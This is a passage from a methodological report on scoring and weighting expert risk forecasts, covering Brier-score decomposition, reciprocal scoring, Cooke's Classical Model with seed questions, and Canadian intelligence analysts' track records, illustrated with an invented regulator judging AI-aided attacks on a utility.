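For one set of forecasts, the scorer replaces each forecast with the share of events that happened among those given the same probability. One in five of the events given 0.2 happened, so those forecasts stay at 0.2. Three in five of the events given 0.8 happened, so those forecasts become 0.6. The corrected forecasts score 0.20, so E4's imperfect calibration added 0.02 to the original score.

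For the other set, the scorer gives every event the overall share, or base rate, which is 0.4 here because four of ten teams got across. That scores 0.24. The corrected forecasts beat it by 0.04, which is what E4 gained by telling the harder utilities from the easier ones. Altogether:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

0.22 = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24

The base-rate part of the Brier score is by far the largest, and E4 can't affect it. A low Brier score on rare events is therefore not evidence of skill. If only one utility in a hundred were vulnerable, a judge who gave a probability of 0 every time would score 0.01 without knowing anything about any of them.

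Ten forecasts are also far too few to establish poor calibration. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives five events a probability of 0.8 will see three or fewer of them happen about 26% of the time. When a judge uses many different probabilities, the scorer has to group similar ones, and the parts of the score then depend somewhat on the grouping.

### Judges who answered different questions

If one judge scores 0.20 and another 0.08, the second may have had easier questions. A simple adjustment is to subtract the average score of everyone who answered the same questions. If others averaged 0.30 on the first judge's questions and 0.05 on the second's, the first judge did better than the others and the second did worse. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) used a version of this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, subtracting a comparison group's average error on each question and dividing by the spread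 of that group's errors, so that questions about oil prices and vaccinations would count equally.

The adjustment misleads when strong judges tend to answer the same questions, because an average judge who answers those questions will look weak. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, address this by estimating each question's difficulty and each judge's skill together. They also have to account for timing, since an election is easier to forecast the night before than months ahead. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* presents a model that accounts for the timing of several forecasts by the same judge on one question, whereas earlier models could do so for only one forecast per question.

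A simpler way to deal with timing is to score each judge every day and average the results. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. One judge says 0.3 for the first 80 days and 0.9 for the last 20, for an average score of 0.394. Another joins for the last 20 days, says 0.9 throughout, and gets 0.01. But the first judge also scored 0.01 on those days, so the scorer should compare the two only on days when both had a forecast.

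When scores are averaged over the days a question is open, questions that close as soon as the event happens reward judges for overstating its probability. Suppose a question closes on day 50 if the event happens and on day 100 if it doesn't. The first day's forecast then makes up a fiftieth of the average if the event happens and a hundredth if it doesn't. A judge who believes the probability is 10% that day gets the best expected score by reporting about 18%. Dividing the total score by the planned 100 days in both cases removes this incentive.

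Every judge should also be compared with a baseline that requires no expertise. The baseline can be "no change" from this year for a quantity, such as next year's number of reported AI-aided attacks, or the past frequency for a yes-or-no event. Weather forecasters often report a *skill score*, the percentage by which a forecast beats the base rate. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the two Brier scores. For E4's ten forecasts, it is 1 − 0.22/0.24, or about 8%. This comparison is slightly unfair to E4, because nobody knew before the exercises that the base rate would be 0.4.

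*Forecasting* points out a worse flaw in the skill score, which is that it isn't proper. Suppose the baseline for a single question is 0.1 and E4 believes 0.3. The baseline's penalty is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes an error of the same size count 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. E4 would get the best expected score by stating about 0.005. The distortion shrinks if the scorer averages over many questions before dividing. Subtracting the baseline's penalty instead avoids the distortion, since E4's answer can't change that penalty.

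### Rare events

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 1%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of this is 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990 if the first expert is right and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 if the second is. The ratio of these probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, is only about 1.09. Someone who initially thought the experts equally likely to be right should now favour the first by 52 to 48. It would take about 250 years without a disaster to reach odds of ten to one.

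A single disaster would be far more informative. If a disaster had occurred in exactly one of the ten years, the evidence would favour the 1% estimate by about nine to one. The expert who gave the lower number can therefore seem right for decades until one disaster shifts the evidence towards the higher estimate.

Evidence about a judge's accuracy accumulates slowly as more forecasts are scored. Suppose a judge gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events and none happens. The chance that none happens is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 if the true probability of each is 5%, and 0.90²⁰ = 0.12 if it is 10%. The result favours 5% over 10% by about three to one, which is weak evidence that the judge did not understate the risk by half.

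The utility needs to know whether the yearly chance of a serious attack is 0.6%, which is below the regulator's limit, or 1.2%, which is above it. Ten years without an attack would be only 1.06 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher. If the regulator oversaw 300 similar utilities for ten years, it could expect about 18 attacks at the lower rate and 36 at the higher, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. This assumes the attacks are independent, but most of them might come in a single week if one group found a flaw in equipment that all the utilities used.

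### Scoring the parts: underwater vehicles

Engineers who send robot submarines under polar ice have a similar problem. They can't communicate with the vehicle there, and there have been too few missions to estimate the chance of loss from past losses. Brito, Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, broke the problem into parts. Experts judged how likely each known fault was to lose the vehicle, and then how likely a repair was to remove the fault:

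chance of loss after the repair = chance of loss from the fault × (1 − chance that the repair works)

After an Arctic expedition, the experts compared the predicted risk with what had happened and found a gap of at most 9%. Their confidence in the repairs had reduced the estimated risk by as much as 24%, which can be enough to determine whether a mission goes ahead.

Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, went back to check the judgments about repairs. In January 2010, five experts on a Canadian-built vehicle, the Explorer, had agreed on a probability that each repair would work. Two identical vehicles then carried out 20 missions, and the operators logged any fault that came back. Grouping the 45 repairs in the published data gives this comparison:

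| Experts' probability that the repair would work | Repairs | Failures to expect | Faults that came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 30 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |

The experts could evidently tell good repairs from doubtful ones, because all five faults that returned were among those they had given 0.5 or less. Their calibration looks worse, since they expected between 12 and 13 faults to return. Scored as forecasts that the fault would not return, their 45 numbers get a Brier score of 0.12. Giving every repair 0.89, the share of faults that did not return, would have scored better, at 0.10.

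However, the outcome doesn't measure quite what the experts were forecasting. Luck alone may keep a fault from returning, especially since some missions last less than an hour. The experts gave three repairs no chance of working, and two of those faults never returned either. Brito and Dawson say the experts tended to underestimate the risks, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

The paper's main conclusion is that predicting whether a fault will return requires both the experts' probability and the effort spent on the repair. That is plausible, but the statistical model rests on only five returning faults. For three of those five, according to the data, nobody had carried out the planned repair or any other. A forecast that a repair will work can't be wrong if nobody makes the repair, so the scorer should void it. For a fourth fault, the experts later rated the repair fully robust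 even though the log showed that the fault had come back, which illustrates why judges shouldn't resolve their own forecasts.

Another vehicle, the Nereid-UI, provides a rough test of a whole estimate. Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments*, separately averaged the optimistic and pessimistic judgments that five experts made of 113 possible failures. The optimistic judgments implied a 55% chance of losing the vehicle on a 20-hour trip under ice, and the pessimistic ones 91%. The vehicle then made 16 missions totalling about 55 hours. Over that time, the optimistic rate predicts about two losses and the pessimistic rate six or seven. In fact, 15 missions succeeded and one aborted because of a software configuration error.

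Even the optimists' estimates look too pessimistic, though several missions were short trials of launching and recovering the vehicle, which are presumably safer than travelling under ice. Brito and Chang conclude that the pessimists did better, but their statistical test mistakenly uses 6 successes instead of 15, which readers can check against the published list of missions.

The regulator can likewise check each part of the utility's estimate separately. It could test the 0.4 against records of attacks on many utilities, the 0.05 against security drills, and the 0.3 against the exercise on the replica. Even if each number is accurate, their product may not be, because the groups that choose this utility may also be the ones best able to beat its defences. But if one number is badly wrong, the regulator has good reason to distrust the overall estimate without waiting for an attack.

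### Reciprocal scoring

Some parts of a risk estimate can't be scored against outcomes. Nobody will observe what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted, and a forecast about 2100 won't resolve in time to reward the forecaster. For these questions, Karger and colleagues propose *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer and earns more the closer the prediction is.

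The idea is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to work out the answer carefully yourself. This works only if forecasters expect each other to make an effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could win by all saying 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that the others would reach the same answer by doing it too, the only sensible choice is to do it.

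The method can also fail if friends in different groups agree on their answers in advance, or if a forecaster ignores good evidence because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss little evidence. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But people who use the same search engines don't have independent chances.

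In a June 2021 test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 online participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. Everyone answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes (outcome scoring), another competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group could win prizes drawn at random. The main measure was a standardised error, where lower is better. The median was −0.53 for outcome scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group.

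On a second measure, which used the participants' full ranges, outcome scoring was slightly but significantly better. That measure deserves little weight. It adds up the squared distances from the truth to all five points of a range, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times, which defeats the purpose of a range.

The experiment is good evidence that people try about as hard when they expect a reciprocal score as when they expect to be scored against outcomes. It is much weaker evidence that their answers are accurate on questions whose outcomes can't be checked. The outcomes in the experiment were less than four weeks away, and superforecasters are good at such short-range questions, so predicting the panel's forecasts was nearly the same as predicting the outcomes. Nobody knows whether this also holds for questions about the year 2100.

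A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other without being accurate. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 that year and the next, and how many lives each of 13 policies would save in 2020. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. Both teams had been reading the same models and news. A forecaster who privately expected 300,000 deaths in 2021 would have lost money by reporting that estimate.

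Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues for using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary accuracy scores on questions about human extinction, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For AI, a judge's reciprocal score might depend mostly on which group is chosen. METR's experts and superforecasters disagreed more than thirtyfold about some extreme events, so the same answer could score well against one panel and badly against the other. Record keepers should therefore store reciprocal scores separately from accuracy scores and name the panel. A good reciprocal score shows that a judge understands what a particular group thinks, and should not count towards a track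 record of accuracy.

### How scoring goes wrong

Even with a proper scoring rule and real outcomes, a published score can mislead if some questions are never resolved. Suppose E4 gives a probability of 0.3 to each of twenty events. Three happen, twelve don't, and five cannot be resolved. If the scorer drops the five, E4's Brier score is 0.17. If all five had happened, it would have been 0.25, and if none had, 0.15. Publishing that range takes one extra line and shows how much the score depends on the missing outcomes.

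Selective scoring is harder to spot, because there may be no record of the missing forecasts. A judge might publicise only their successes, or a company might test many experts and present the best one as proven. If a hundred people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one gets nine or more right. The remedy is to fix the list of judges and questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and to score everything on it.

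When there are few questions, one disputed resolution can change a judge's standing. In the table of ten exercises, E4 gave the team a 0.8 probability of getting across at utility 7, and the team failed. If the referees later decided that it had succeeded, E4's Brier score would improve from 0.22 to 0.16. The scorer should publish both figures until the dispute is settled, and the people who settle it shouldn't know which judge would benefit.

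Scoring is hardest when a forecast changes the outcome. The utility fails the regulator's test if E4's number is above 0.5. Suppose E4 believes that an attacking group would get across with probability 0.6, but that this would fall to 0.05 if the regulator made the utility separate its networks. If E4 honestly says 0.6, the regulator acts, the group probably fails, and E4's expected Brier penalty is 0.35. If E4 says 0.5, the regulator does nothing and the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. The Brier score is proper for weather forecasts, but here it would reward E4 for giving a lower number that leaves the utility exposed.

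Asking for a forecast that applies only if the utility changes nothing, and voiding it otherwise, helps. But then the most important warnings never get a score, and a judge with a weak case can avoid being scored by giving a warning that leads the utility to act. It is better to keep the old network on the replica and run the exercise there even after the utility has improved the real one. The underwater vehicle teams also asked for separate judgments about the danger of a fault and the success of its repair. E4 could likewise give 0.6 for the old network and a separate probability that the new barrier will hold. The testers could then check both, and a successful warning wouldn't count against the person who gave it.

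## Testing and weighting experts with questions whose answers are known

The exercise on the replica ends in September 2027, and the regulator may have to decide before then how much to trust E4's estimate of 0.3. The organisers can test E4 sooner by asking *seed questions*, which are questions from the expert's field whose answers the organisers already know or will soon know. E4 shouldn't know the answers, but should be able to say how uncertain they are about them.

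The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, scores experts on seed questions, whose answers are known, and gives better scorers more weight in the combined estimate, an approach called *performance weighting*. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred panels that have used the method, on subjects such as volcanoes, nuclear safety and public health.

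### Scoring an expert's ranges

The experts estimate quantities, giving three values, or *quantiles*, for each. They think these values have a 5%, 50% (the median) and 95% chance of being too high. E4's 0.3 therefore has to become an estimate of a quantity, such as the percentage of qualifying teams that get across in the exercise. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) mentions a version for probabilities of events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it.

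The three values create four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For *N* seed questions, the analyst compares these expected shares (*p*ᵢ) with the actual shares (*s*ᵢ):

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. *T* is 0 if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The *calibration score* is the p-value of this test, the probability that an expert with accurate quantiles would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Analysts compute it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

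Suppose E4 and a colleague, E9, each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| E4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| E9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

E4's *T* is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.5 ln 1.11), or about 1.5. E9's ranges missed the true value six times out of ten, when they should have missed about once.

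Small differences between scores mean little. With ten questions, nobody can score above 0.83, because the true answers can't split exactly 5, 45, 45 and 5%. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges, except that one had four medians exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true answer equal to the median counts as in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

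An expert could get a decent calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an *information score*:

Information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the whole range that interval *i* covers. For a percentage, the whole range is 0 to 100. For other quantities, analysts usually take the lowest and highest values among the panel's answers and the true answer, if they know it, and extend this range by 10% at each end. The score is higher when an expert puts most of the probability in a small part of the range.

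Suppose E4's three values for the exercise are 10%, 30% and 60%, and E9's are 60%, 70% and 80%. Their information scores are 0.41 and 1.16. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off:

weight ∝ calibration × information, or 0 below the cut-off

The product of the calibration and information scores is 0.28 for E4 and 0.002 for E9, so E4 gets more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an overconfident expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving even narrower ranges.

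Instead of fixing the cut-off at 0.05, the software tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keeps the one that produces the best combined estimate on the seed questions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that the weights need a cut-off to be a proper score in the long run, so that experts who answer many questions can expect the most weight by stating their true beliefs.

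That guarantee applies to a large set of answers. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether experts also have a reason to be honest about each quantity. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that rewarding single answers and finding well-calibrated experts are different goals. In his example, two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days, and each gives every probability from 5% to 95%, in steps of ten points, on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second is badly calibrated but has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

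The example shows that the two kinds of score can disagree, but not that calibration is the better basis for weights. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, whose forecasts perfectly separate rainy days from dry ones.

### What the weights do to the estimate

The analyst combines the experts' judgments by averaging their probabilities. If E4 thinks there is a 95% chance that the share of successful teams is below 60%, and E9 thinks there is a 5% chance, the equal-weight average is 50%. Repeating this for thresholds other than 60% gives the combined distribution. The last column below shows what the utility's yearly chance of a serious attack would be if the median also held for real attackers.

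| | 5% value | Median | 95% value | Utility's yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.6% |
| E9 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 1.4% |
| Equal weights | 12% | 60% | 79% | 1.2% |
| Performance weights, E9 below the cut-off | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.6% |

The utility fails the regulator's 1% test with equal weights but passes with performance weights. Using means instead of medians gives the same results, though the utility then only narrowly fails with equal weights. The outcome therefore depends on how the experts answered ten questions about other subjects, so those questions need to be good.

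Averaging the experts' three values directly is simpler but risky. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that such averages failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. Murray and colleagues' simulation avoids this problem because it picks one expert at random each time, which amounts to averaging the distributions with equal weights.

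In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions on topics such as fish catches. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and performance weighting gave all the weight to two of them. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting and equal weighting produced similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider. The combined estimates had a calibration score of 0.93 with performance weights and 0.04 with equal weights.

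### Most experts fail, but most panels don't

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and more than half scored below 0.005. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the set to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 established specialists scored above 0.05 on questions from their own fields.

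Combining experts' estimates removes much of the overconfidence, whatever the weights. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined estimates, a third of them equally weighted, from 74 studies. Only 6.7% scored below 0.05, compared with 73% of individual experts in an older set of studies. One expert's overly narrow range matters less when colleagues give narrow ranges around different values, because the average of their distributions covers all of those ranges.

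Performance weights usually look even better on the seed questions themselves. Cooke and Goossens found that, judged by calibration times information, equal weights beat both performance weights and the best single expert in only one of the 45 panels in the TU Delft database. Performance weights beat equal weights in 31 of the 33 later studies. The gain often comes from more informative estimates. In the TU Delft panel closest to AI risk, which had 13 experts on information security, equal weights were slightly better calibrated (0.80 against 0.71), but performance weights were much more informative (1.72 against 1.01).

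### Clemen's objection

These comparisons test the weights on the same questions that determined them. A method that picks whoever did best on ten questions will look good on those ten, even if that person was lucky. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, therefore removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance.

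Cooke replied with a test on 13 studies that had at least 16 seed questions. He set the weights using half of each study's questions, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gave the probability of at least 20 wins by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21 wins. The probability of at least 20 is 0.0047. The two comparisons from each study also use the same experts, so the evidence is weaker than either figure implies.

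He also argued that Clemen's test is biased. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, and each gets half the weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's predictions fit the remaining tosses better and get four times the weight of the second expert's. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, although the removed toss it is tested on was a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the combined forecast does badly every time.

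The bias is real, but it arises because a single question can change the weights a lot, which is a weakness of any short test. Other researchers' results were mixed. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they analysed 28 studies, but none when they analysed 40. Cooke found large unexplained differences between their figures and the published ones, and could not match six of the 28 studies to the database. Eggstaff and colleagues then tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights.

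Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and they averaged the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. In the larger set, they did better in 42 of 49, and *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) puts the probability of that happening by chance at less than one in five million.

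Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the higher scores of performance weights, but those scores are calibration multiplied by information. On calibration alone, performance weights did worse than equal weights on the held-out questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54. Their combined score was higher because their ranges were more informative. Cooke and colleagues regard the loss of calibration as modest, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But two held-out questions can hardly reveal poor calibration, so a decent average on such tests is weak evidence of good calibration. A regulator who mainly fears underestimating a risk might reasonably prefer the wider range that equal weights produce.

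Performance weights also seem to improve best guesses. In Eggstaff and colleagues' tests, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of predictions, but the improvement may be fairly small. Cooke and colleagues compared both methods with a plain average of the experts' medians. The plain average's typical error was 1.65 times that of performance weights and 1.46 times that of equally weighted distributions. Most of the gain over the plain average therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no seed questions.

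An expert's weight can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method in general, not the particular weights in any one study.

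Researchers also tested whether the differences between experts are real by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Chance alone would produce that result in only two or three studies, so some experts are evidently better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

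Someone can accept that experts differ and still weight them equally, because ten questions may be too few to tell who is better. Evidence that experts differ therefore doesn't refute equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does, because in their view equal weighting assumes that experts don't differ.

The hardest thing to test is whether good answers to seed questions predict good answers to the real questions. None of the 33 studies has outcomes for its real questions, and only two of the 45 older ones do. In one of those, a property firm asked five experts about office rents in Dutch cities and then about rents for its own buildings. One portfolio manager received all the weight. A year later, 31 answers were known, including the 16 that had determined the weights. On these 31, the manager's calibration score was 0.82 and the equal-weight combination's was 0.005, but Cooke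 and Goossens note that the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the truth.

Cooke developed the Classical Model and co-wrote most of the favourable reviews. The data are public, so others can check them, as Clemen did. Hanea and Nane cite two other critics, Bolger and Rowe, who argued in 2015 that only experiments can show whether weighting experts unequally helps.

### Equal weights and discussion

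Equal weights need no seed questions, which take time to write. Cooke and Goossens say that most of their studies took one to three person-months, and that leaving out the seed questions would reduce this somewhat. Equal weights are also easier to defend to a panel. In 15 of the 33 studies, one version of performance weighting gave a single expert all the weight. Cooke says that the other experts aren't rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed. This argument is less convincing when experts disagree about how the world works, as the two groups in the malware pilot did. If E4 gets all the weight, E9's reasons for expecting 70% still belong in the record.

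A panel's scores on the test questions can help in choosing between performance weights and equal weights. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did about twice as well as equal weights on held-out questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as well when it was lower. Unequal weights therefore add little if no expert on the panel scores well.

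Other methods rely on discussion. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer alone, compare answers and reasons, and then answer again in private. An analyst combines the second answers, usually with equal weights. Murray and colleagues' elicitation follows this pattern. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts also answer alone first, but after discussion they agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing them all.

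Discussion can correct errors that weighting can't, such as E4's assumption about the map. Under performance weighting alone, an expert who had misread the question would have kept full weight if their seed scores were excellent. But a confident speaker can also pull everyone toward a wrong answer during discussion, and nobody would notice without seed questions.

The organisers can combine the two methods by putting seed questions to an IDEA panel, scoring the answers given after discussion, and publishing the estimate under each set of weights. In the utility's case, the regulator would then see that the verdict depends on how much to trust E9.

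### Seed questions for AI risk

None of the 49 panels was about AI, although some dealt with terrorism and biological weapons. Of the AI studies described earlier, Lorenz and Fritz's is the closest to a seed-question test. In it, language models predicted benchmark scores that the researchers already knew. Other AI risk studies may have used seed questions, but the evidence for performance weighting comes from other fields.

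Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the experts' own field whose answers will appear shortly after the session. Questions from that field whose answers exist but are unpublished are also acceptable, as are questions from a neighbouring field whose answers are forthcoming. Questions from a neighbouring field whose answers already exist are a last resort. A good seed question has the same format as the real questions, requires the same kind of reasoning and doesn't test memory. General-knowledge questions are no use because scores on them don't predict how well experts do in their own field.

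For the utility, the options might look like this:

| Possible seed question | When the answer is available | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model M's published score on a hacking benchmark | Already | Experts may remember it or look it up |
| Percentage of a laboratory's unpublished hacking tasks that Model M completes | Next month | Tests knowledge of the model, not of utilities |
| Median time that testers took to reach the control network in last year's drills at other utilities | Already, but only the regulator has it | Says nothing about AI, and an expert may have taken part |
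| Percentage of teams that get across in a small pilot of the replica exercise | Next month | A pilot provides only a few such questions |

No row is good enough alone, but a mixture of the last three would cover both halves of E4's task. An expert on power companies might do badly on the questions about AI, and an AI expert might do badly on those about power companies. The organisers could use these results to decide which parts of the risk model each person should estimate.

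Published benchmarks are especially risky as test questions when the experts are language models, because the answers may be in their training data. Each answer must have become public after the model's training ended, and the model must have no web access.

AI changes so fast that an expert's good score may soon be out of date. An expert who judged the models of early 2026 well could be badly wrong about those of 2027. The ability to set sensible ranges may outlast knowledge of any one model, but that would need checking. Organisers would be prudent to ask new seed questions whenever a major release leads them to request new estimates, and to record the date of each score.

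Another difficulty is that an expert's errors on AI questions tend to be correlated, while the calibration test treats each answer as independent evidence. If ten questions all concern Model M's benchmark scores, an expert who slightly underestimates the model could miss every one for the same reason. Cooke and Goossens describe a Dutch flood study with 47 seed questions, many of them repeated readings from the same measuring stations. For comparisons with other studies, the analysts counted them as only ten. AI panels should use seed questions that cover different models, tasks and targets. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 seed questions, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke first suggested.

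Seed questions produce scores even when they are poorly chosen. For a study of space debris, the organisers asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had varied randomly. Cooke and Goossens count this as a failure of the questions, since the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. Testing the questions on one or two specialists outside the panel could catch such problems early.

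For some AI risks, there may be no suitable seed questions. Predicting next month's test results is clearly related to judging whether Model M can get a group into a control network, but it is much harder to argue that it is related to judging whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Cooke and Goossens advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to settle for a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion. Analysts should then label the published result as a survey and not suggest that the experts have been tested.

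## What track records have shown in intelligence analysis and AI forecasting

When a risk has no suitable seed questions, a regulator might prefer experts who have been right before. That makes sense only if people who forecast well one year also forecast well the next, and if their accuracy carries over from questions that resolve within months to questions such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. There is fairly good evidence that accuracy lasts from year to year, though most of it comes from geopolitics. Nobody has yet properly tested whether it carries over to questions about AI catastrophes.

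### A Canadian intelligence unit keeps score

In the 2000s, Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. He assigned numbers to the division's probability words, much as Kent had proposed, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, but the psychologist David Mandel writes in Policy Options that they reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean and later made it possible to measure accuracy.

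Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgments. Mandel and Barnes excluded the explanations and conditional forecasts (about 40%), 372 forecasts that had no number because the analyst had used a word like "could" or "might", and 381 that were too vague to judge clearly whether the event had happened. They dropped 48 more, mostly because a team had made them, which left 1,514 forecasts. Two specialists from outside the division judged the outcomes. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

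The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, which splits into the same parts as E4's:

0.074 = 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (base-rate uncertainty)

The analysts' score was 69% better than the 0.240 they would have received by giving every event the base rate. For E4's ten invented forecasts, the improvement was 8%. About 94% of the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Their discrimination was also high. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, they had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time, counting ties as half.

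The way analysts worded their forecasts may make these results look better than they should. An analyst can give "A will attack B" a 10% chance or "A will not attack B" a 90% chance, and the Brier penalty is the same. But suppose an analyst who knows only that wars rarely start makes forecasts for a hundred quiet borders, using each wording for half of them. If no war breaks out, all the "will not attack" events happen and none of the "will attack" events do, so the analyst appears to have perfectly distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't. The Canadian forecasts included both wordings. A comparison with a forecast of "no change" would show how much this matters, but Mandel and Barnes don't report one.

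They checked whether leaving out the vague forecasts had made the analysts look better. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they included unclear outcomes as partial ones, and to 0.097 when they treated forecasts without numbers as 50%. This is reassuring, but it isn't the worst case, because a forecast whose unknown outcome counts as 0.5 can't have a squared error above 0.25.

Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, scoring 95% against 91% on the measure that compares pairs of events. The difference is statistically significant if every forecast counts as independent evidence, but only seven of the 15 analysts were senior, including two who became senior during the study. Weaker analysts may also have left before they could become senior. Because this compares groups with different amounts of experience, it doesn't show whether the most accurate analysts in 2006 were still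 the most accurate in 2010.

*A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) reported similar results for 1,422 forecasts, although the two sets of forecasts probably overlap.

### Correcting underconfidence

The analysts' main fault was caution. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more cautious in difficult forecasts and in those that mattered most to policymakers. People are usually overconfident about difficult questions, so Mandel and Barnes suspect that these analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients.

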